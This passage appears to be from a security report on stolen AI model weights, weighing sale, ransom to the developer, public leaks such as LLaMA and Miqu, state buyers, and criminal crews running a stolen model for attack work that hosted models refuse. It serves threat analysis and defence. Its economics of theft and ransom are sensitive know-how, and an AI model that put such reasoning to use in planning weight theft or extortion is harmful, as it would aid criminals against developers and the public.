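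TeamPCP made a similar offer the same month for code belonging to GitHub, the Microsoft company that stores much of the world's software. The Hacker News (2026) reported that GitHub was investigating. This time the group offered samples and said it would destroy its own copy after a single sale, according to MyBroadband. On 13 June the extortion group Lapsus$ offered 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories to the highest private bidder, according to Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included*. Either the two groups were working together or a copy had passed from one to the other. A buyer who had paid for exclusive use in May would have had good reason to think TeamPCP had broken its promise.

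No offer of stolen frontier weights became public in 2026. But a private sale like Williams's would leave no trace on a forum, and investigators might not learn of it for years.

### Demanding a ransom from the developer

A thief who demands a ransom can prove the weights are real, because the developer can check a sample against its own files within minutes. The developer also has the most to lose, so it might pay more than any criminal buyer.

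Criminals have begun to hold AI models to ransom. Mandiant worked on several such cases in the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. The victims were North American and European firms in media, technology and healthcare, and the attackers took source code and prompts as well as models. One group stole a healthcare company's drug research and a model it had developed, and threatened to publish both. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes another case, in which attackers took prompts, code and passwords from a company that made AI tools for generating media.

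Neither account gives the size of the stolen models or mentions whether anyone paid. The healthcare model was probably far smaller than a frontier model, and the company may have been more worried about the drug research. But the cases show that some thieves think models are worth threatening to publish. Thieves may find more models to steal in future, as companies' custom models on their own servers are also likely to become targets, according to a Financial Times report summarised by LB.ua.

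In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and took employee passwords and confidential files. It demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards, and later that it publish the source code of its drivers. Nvidia refused both demands, and the group leaked some of the files. These were unusual demands from a group with several teenage members, so they are weak evidence of how a technology company would answer a private request for money.

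Most victims refuse to pay when attackers steal data without locking any computers. Coveware reported that only 19% of them paid in the third quarter of 2025. One reason is that the victim gets only a promise that the data will be deleted. In 2024 the US company Change Healthcare paid a $22 million ransom, but the affiliate who had carried out the attack claimed to have been cheated of a share and to still have the data. A second group then demanded more money for it. When police took over LockBit's systems that year, they found data from victims who had already paid for its deletion.

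A frontier developer would have the same doubts but much more at stake. Publication would give competitors its model for free and make any dangerous abilities available to everyone. The developer might pay just to delay publication by a few months, since the leak would do less damage once it had released a better model. A thief who waits therefore loses bargaining power. Governments would probably be involved from the start, and they might oppose a payment or concentrate on finding the thief before the deadline. A gang that demands a ransom is therefore under much more pressure than one that uses the model quietly.

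### Weights that people gave away

In the best-known leaks of model weights, the files became free to download almost immediately. Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Hobbyists soon wrote software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Meta had published the code for running the models, so the hobbyists didn't have to guess at the design.

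Miqu, a model with 70 billion parameters, appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in January 2024. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, said it was an old Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early customer. It was already quantized and used the same design as Meta's Llama 2, so people could run it with existing software. Mensch also said it carried a watermark. A criminal buyer would have to worry about such hidden marks, because the developer could use them to recognise a copy and perhaps identify the person it came from.

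In October 2022 hackers broke into NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures. Its image models soon circulated on file-sharing networks, and users could run them on a home graphics card. The hackers, or someone who got the weights from them, apparently preferred to give them away.

All of these models were small enough for many hobbyists to run, and the LLaMA and Miqu leakers had received the weights without breaking in. A frontier-scale model would have fewer users at first, but any group able to hire a GPU node could try it, and hosting companies might offer it to customers who didn't ask where it came from. A public leak could therefore affect crime more than a sale to one gang. This could realistically happen if a seller found no buyer and published the files out of anger or for fame, as TeamPCP threatened to do.

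### A state as the buyer

A government would be a better customer for stolen weights than most criminals. Its engineers could test the weights on their own GPUs, and it could pay from an intelligence budget and keep the purchase secret. It could also offer protection from arrest, which a ransomware leader might value more than money. Russian brokers already pay criminals and insiders for exploits, and one has publicly offered up to $20 million for tools that take over a phone.

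Some state-linked hackers want AI secrets. Ticong reports that UNC6508, the group Google suspects of running open models in hacked clouds, has also targeted proprietary AI research. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential documents about the company's AI computing systems while he was setting up a business in China. He took designs rather than weights, largely for use in his own company.

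A state may have cheaper options than buying stolen weights. It can steal them with its own hackers, or copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers. According to Mitchell, Google regularly sees distillation campaigns against its models, some with more than 100 million prompts. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had not seen state-backed hacking groups attack frontier models directly. But if a state's own attempts failed, an insider or criminal who had stolen the weights would be in a strong position to bargain.

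Selling to a broker is a considerable risk for the thief, who has nobody to complain to if the broker takes the files and refuses to pay. The sale also turns what might have been a fraud case into an espionage case. Williams lost a well-paid job and a security clearance for $1.3 million.

### The best case for running the weights

The group most likely to run a stolen model is an experienced ransomware crew that has obtained a model of about a trillion parameters soon after its release, along with the developer's serving code. Such a crew already has people who break into networks, so it can make money from better hacking. It would rent a node for a few days before each large attack, keep the model to itself, and use it mainly for work that hosted models refuse.

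Under these conditions the model costs only a few thousand dollars in rent per attack. The crew needs no customers, and the developer may never learn of the theft. The crew also has little reason to sell, since a buyer would compete for the same victims and might attract the attention the crew has so far avoided. Herley and Florêncio's argument supports this, because people who can get the full value out of stolen goods don't need to sell them.

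The case for running stolen weights weakens quickly if any of these conditions fails. With a 5-trillion-parameter model, the group needs five nodes instead of one. Without the serving code, it may spend most of the model's useful life trying to get the model working. If open models catch up in four to seven months, the group has to repeat the theft to keep its advantage.

### The best case for selling

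Selling makes most sense for an insider, or for a crew that broke in and found weights it can't run. Such a thief has no GPUs or engineers, and the model loses value with each month of delay. The best buyer is one the thief already deals with, such as a broker who serves a government. They can split the payment, with part due on delivery and the rest once the buyer's engineers have the model running.

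A single sale at Williams's price would bring an insider $1.3 million. WormGPT's 200 paying users, at $60 a month each, would take nine years to pay that much, and the operator would have to rent GPUs the whole time.

Finding a buyer would be the hard part of selling stolen weights. Thieves without a contact would have to advertise. Buyers would then be as suspicious of them as they were of the Shadow Brokers, and some of those buyers would be undercover police. The thieves might earn more by demanding a ransom, because the developer knows that the files are real.
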